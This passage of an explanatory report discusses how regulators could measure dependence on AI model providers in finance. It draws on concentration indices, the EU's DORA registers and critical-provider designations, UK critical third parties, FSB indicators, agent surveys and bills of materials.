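$$70^2 + 30^2 = 5{,}800$$

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same index. That number falls from about 3.6 to 1.7, although no firm has changed supplier. Both index values are above 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. But a regulator who had only the first value would expect A's failure to affect four firms, when it would affect seven.

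If the vendors refuse to name their providers, the regulator can still calculate a range for the index. It is lowest, at 2,800, if the three vendors use three different providers other than A and B. It is highest, at 5,800, if they all use A. If one vendor discloses that it uses A, the minimum rises to 3,600. The regulator can calculate this range only if the record marks the vendors' models as known unknowns.

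### What the index leaves out

Every firm in the example counts equally, whatever it uses the model for. Suppose the regulator also asks each firm whether a critical service depends on the model and whether the firm has a tested fallback.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that rely on it | 7 | 3 |
| Firms that need it for a critical service | 2 | 3 |
| Those firms with a working fallback | 1 | 0 |
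| Critical services that stop if it fails | 1 | 3 |

Provider A contributes 4,900 of the index's 5,800 points, but Provider B's failure would do more damage, so a regulator who watched only the largest provider would miss B.

The index also depends on which layer the regulator measures. If A and B both rent their machines from the same cloud company, a failure there could stop all ten firms. The index would be 10,000 for cloud hosts but still 5,800 for model providers. Neither figure measures shared mistakes, although models from unrelated companies often make the same mistakes.

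### What EU financial firms file

Finance has the closest thing to a national map of these dependencies. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset businesses to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that provides software, cloud computing or data analytics counts as an ICT provider. A bank's contract with a model developer therefore belongs in the register, even though DORA has no special rules for AI.

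Templates that the European Commission adopted in 2024 collect much of the information that the index leaves out. A bank uses them to link each contract to the supplier, the type of service and the business function it supports. For critical or important functions, the bank also assesses how hard the supplier would be to replace and states whether it has an exit plan.

The register can also cover subcontractors. The direct supplier has rank 1, a company that the supplier relies on has rank 2, and so on. If a bank bought the refund assistant's fraud-check agent for a critical function, the vendor would have rank 1 and provider A rank 2. But the bank has to list only the subcontractors whose failure would impair the security or continuity of a service that supports a critical or important function. If the bank judged that the fraud check did not support such a function, it could list only the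 vendor.

Other gaps matter more for AI. The bank still has to get A's name from the vendor. The templates list types of service, such as software licensing and cloud software, but have no type specifically for AI models, so an official who wants to count them has to know which companies to search for. A bank that gets a model through a cloud company may also record only the cloud company, particularly if that company runs the model on its own machines.

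### Which providers the EU oversees

EU authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers need direct oversight. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and markets first collected the registers' data on ICT contracts, then assessed how critical each supplier was, following Article 31 of DORA.

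The article has four criteria: how badly a large failure at the provider would affect finance, how important the provider's customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it is to replace. Reliance through subcontractors also counts, so a model developer could qualify even if most banks used its models through other companies.

In November 2025 EU regulators designated 19 critical providers under DORA. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes them as a mix of cloud companies, data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to models as well as computing. As of December 3, 2026, it did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other dedicated model developer, according to Business Quarter's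 *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

At a conference in Paris on December 2, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps to direct the oversight, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but nobody gave a timetable. The lead overseer can demand information from designated providers, inspect them and issue recommendations, and providers can face financial penalties in some circumstances.

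A developer's absence from the list is weak evidence that banks don't depend on it. The authorities chose the 19 companies more than a year ago, and Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) said at the time that some companies left off could arguably meet the criteria. It also suggested that overseers could reach suppliers further down the chain by examining how the designated companies subcontract. This could help with models that banks get through a cloud company, but not with those they get through a small software vendor.

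### The UK's critical third parties

The UK has a similar regime, but the Treasury decides which providers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The FCA's *Critical third parties* says the test is whether disruption at the provider could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, took effect on July 13, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 cloud outage that affected numerous financial firms as a sign of how much the sector relies on a few suppliers.

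Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties on November 17. None of the nine firms on the list is a dedicated model developer, and the government expects the number to stay small. The nine are also not independent points of failure. Form3, which processes payments, runs its services across several cloud providers, so a bank that relies on Form3 also relies on those providers. A list of names shows neither this dependence nor the added safety that using several providers should bring.

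UK oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system. Regulators can gather information about those services, test their resilience and make rules for the companies that provide them. For a model developer, they would have to decide which uses of a model count as such a service, since a bank might use the same model to read insurance claims and to write greetings for its staff.

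The EU and UK authorities signed an agreement on overseeing critical providers in January 2026, so the two systems could cooperate. The largest model developers sell to banks in both places, so separate inquiries would often go to the same company.

### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators in five areas. The table compares examples from each area with what a regulator could learn from a collection of bills of materials.

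| Area | Examples of indicators | Could bills of materials supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties built or that use pre-trained models | Mostly |
| Criticality | Number of critical applications that use outside AI | No, because they list parts and not how much each service matters |
| Concentration | Number of critical services behind one provider or closely connected providers | Only the links to the provider |
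| Substitutability | Time and cost of switching, number of competing providers | No |
| Systemic importance | Number of major institutions whose critical operations need outside AI | No, but regulators already know which institutions are major |

Most authorities are far from having these figures. In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. A few tried to assess which AI services were critical, but there was little sign that any had studied in depth how easily firms could replace them.

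The best public numbers come from a survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In 2024, third parties had implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The survey also asked firms to name their main model providers. The three named most often accounted for 44% of the names given, up from 18%.

That is a large rise, but 44% is a share of the names on a form, so it doesn't measure how many services would stop if the three providers failed. It doesn't determine the concentration index either. If the rest of the market was very fragmented, the index would be about 650 if the three providers had equal shares and about 1,900 if one of them had almost all of the 44%.

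Firms in the survey rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material, which suggests that a provider's failure in 2024 would have caused mostly minor disruption. However, these ratings are the firms' own assessments, and they may be out of date after two years in a fast-changing market.

Inconsistent definitions also make concentration harder to measure. The FSB found that when firms modify a model from an outside supplier, some report it as third-party and others as their own. The shop could report its fine-tuned checker either way. If half of the firms that use developer B's model call it their own, a survey could miss half of the dependence on B.

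### Which models agents run on

Few studies count the models behind agents in particular. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents from information available up to the end of 2025. To be included, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, an agent had to be publicly available and easy to use, and its developer had to be worth more than $1 billion. The team filled in 1,350 fields, or 45 for each agent.

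Nearly all the agents relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The University of Cambridge account excludes Chinese agents from this claim. The AI Agent Index's website counts five of the 30 developers as Chinese, so it is safest to apply "nearly all" only to agents from the other 25. Even if those agents were split equally between the three families, the concentration index would be about 3,300.

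The finding is good evidence that the best-known agents share a few suppliers, but weaker evidence about the whole economy. The sample excludes agents from small companies, such as the fraud-check vendor, and agents that businesses build for themselves. It counts products, so an agent with a million users has the same weight as one with a thousand. Some of the 30, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, come from model developers and, as expected, run on their makers' models.

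An agent that works with all three model families is also much safer than one that needs a particular model. A regulator would benefit from knowing how many agents stop working when GPT is unavailable, but a list of the models each agent supports doesn't provide that number.

The method also depends on what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Companies are more open about their models, but not always. For example, a researcher who relied on Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 would have wrongly counted the model as Cursor's own.

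No comparable count seems to exist for the agents regulators would worry about most, those inside banks, hospitals or government offices.

### What bills of materials would add

The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, the ECB recommends that financial firms map their own dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions.

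Bills of materials could make this much less repetitive. Suppose 20 banks buy the same fraud-check agent. Each bank now has to ask the vendor which model the agent uses and enter the answer in its own register. If the vendor published one record naming model provider A, the regulator could connect all 20 banks to A. If the vendor later switched to provider B, one new record would update the information for all 20 banks.

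The regulator would still need the banks' registers, because the vendor's record doesn't show what each bank uses the agent for. With both, the regulator could run the shop's graph analysis on the whole sector and list, for each provider, the critical functions that would stop if that provider failed. This list would be more useful than an index, because officials could see which banks to call and where a fallback would help most.

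### Obstacles to adding up the records

Merging the entries is hard because large providers operate through many companies. The UK designated Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, but a bank elsewhere may have a contract with a different subsidiary. Regulators could use existing legal entity identifiers to group subsidiaries under a parent. Models have no equivalent identifiers, so resold models are especially hard to match.

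Nobody outside finance has to file anything like the DORA register. The general disclosure rules mostly let an authority ask one company about one system, which is a poor way to map dependencies across companies. Even in finance, only the banks have to file, not their vendors.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem for a national collection than for one company's record. An attacker who stole the regulator's database would learn which provider to attack to stop the most banks. Even if the regulator published only totals, these can reveal a lot about a small group. In the ten-firm example, anyone who knew the number of firms and the index of 5,800 could work out the split, because 7 and 3 are the only whole numbers that add up to ten and whose squares add up to 58.

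Double counting can make the figures too high or too low. A bank that pays for A and keeps B as a fallback is safer than a bank with A alone, but a count of contracts makes it look more dependent because it has two. One request may also appear in the records of the bank, the vendor and the cloud company. The regulator should therefore count each service once and, as in the shop's graph, mark which providers are alternatives.

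Some agents also switch models too often for a register to name one main provider. For example, a gateway can send each request to whichever model is cheapest that minute. National authorities collect the DORA registers once a year, so an entry could be out of date for most of that year. For these systems, a quarterly summary of how many calls went to each provider would be more informative than a snapshot. Frequent switching can make a service less dependent on any one model, since a service that has already run on model B for a week can probably manage without model A. However, if it reaches both models through the same gateway, it still depends on that gateway.

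### Surveys and reports from providers

A regulator may not need all this detail. In the ten-firm example, asking three vendors one question was enough to correct the index from 2,800 to 5,800. Asking the vendors with the most customers first would often reveal more than collecting a full record from every bank.

A sample can also be accurate enough for many decisions. If a regulator checks 200 randomly chosen services and finds that 60% depend on provider A, the true share is probably between about 53% and 67%. Provider A deserves attention anywhere in that range.

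Surveys work best when they are short. Several authorities told the FSB that they would prefer a few high-value questions, and one credited the simplicity of its voluntary survey for a very high response rate. But firms can report only what they know. The shop, for example, would have named provider A as the planner's supplier and missed both the fraud-check agent and the embedding model. Voluntary surveys may also be biased toward firms that already keep good records. AI surveys are also hard to compare. ECB researchers warned that they use different definitions, populations and questions, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

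Reports from model providers would avoid some of these problems. A dozen or so companies could tell regulators in confidence which banks, vendors and cloud resellers they serve. In the example, A would list four firms and three vendors, and the regulator would then ask the vendors for their customers. The FSB notes that existing surveys generally leave out AI suppliers, which seems like an obvious gap to fill.

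But providers also lack some information. Provider A can't tell whether a customer's requests are for fraud checks or staff newsletters. Developer B can report even less, because anyone can download its weights without becoming a customer. The copies would keep working if B closed, so not knowing who uses them matters little for outages, but it matters a good deal if researchers find a flaw that all the copies share.

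Regulators can also learn from past failures. Third parties caused a third of the ICT failures in the first annual report on incidents under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Separately, the ECB attributes about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to outside suppliers (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). The two figures cover different kinds of incident, and neither shows how many began with a model provider. Adding that question to the incident form would take very little effort.

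Outages can reveal dependence that nobody reported. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. The study needed only outage times and market data, not a register. It can show that traders as a group relied on ChatGPT, but not which traders did or what they used it for.

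There is therefore a fairly strong case for starting with these lighter methods. A regulator could survey firms briefly, collect reports from the main providers and vendors, and ask for full bills of materials only for the few hundred services whose loss would hurt the economy most. Percentages are enough to decide whether to oversee a provider. But when a provider fails or a government bars it, as happened to Anthropic, officials need the names of the services that use it, and a survey from the year before probably won't include them.
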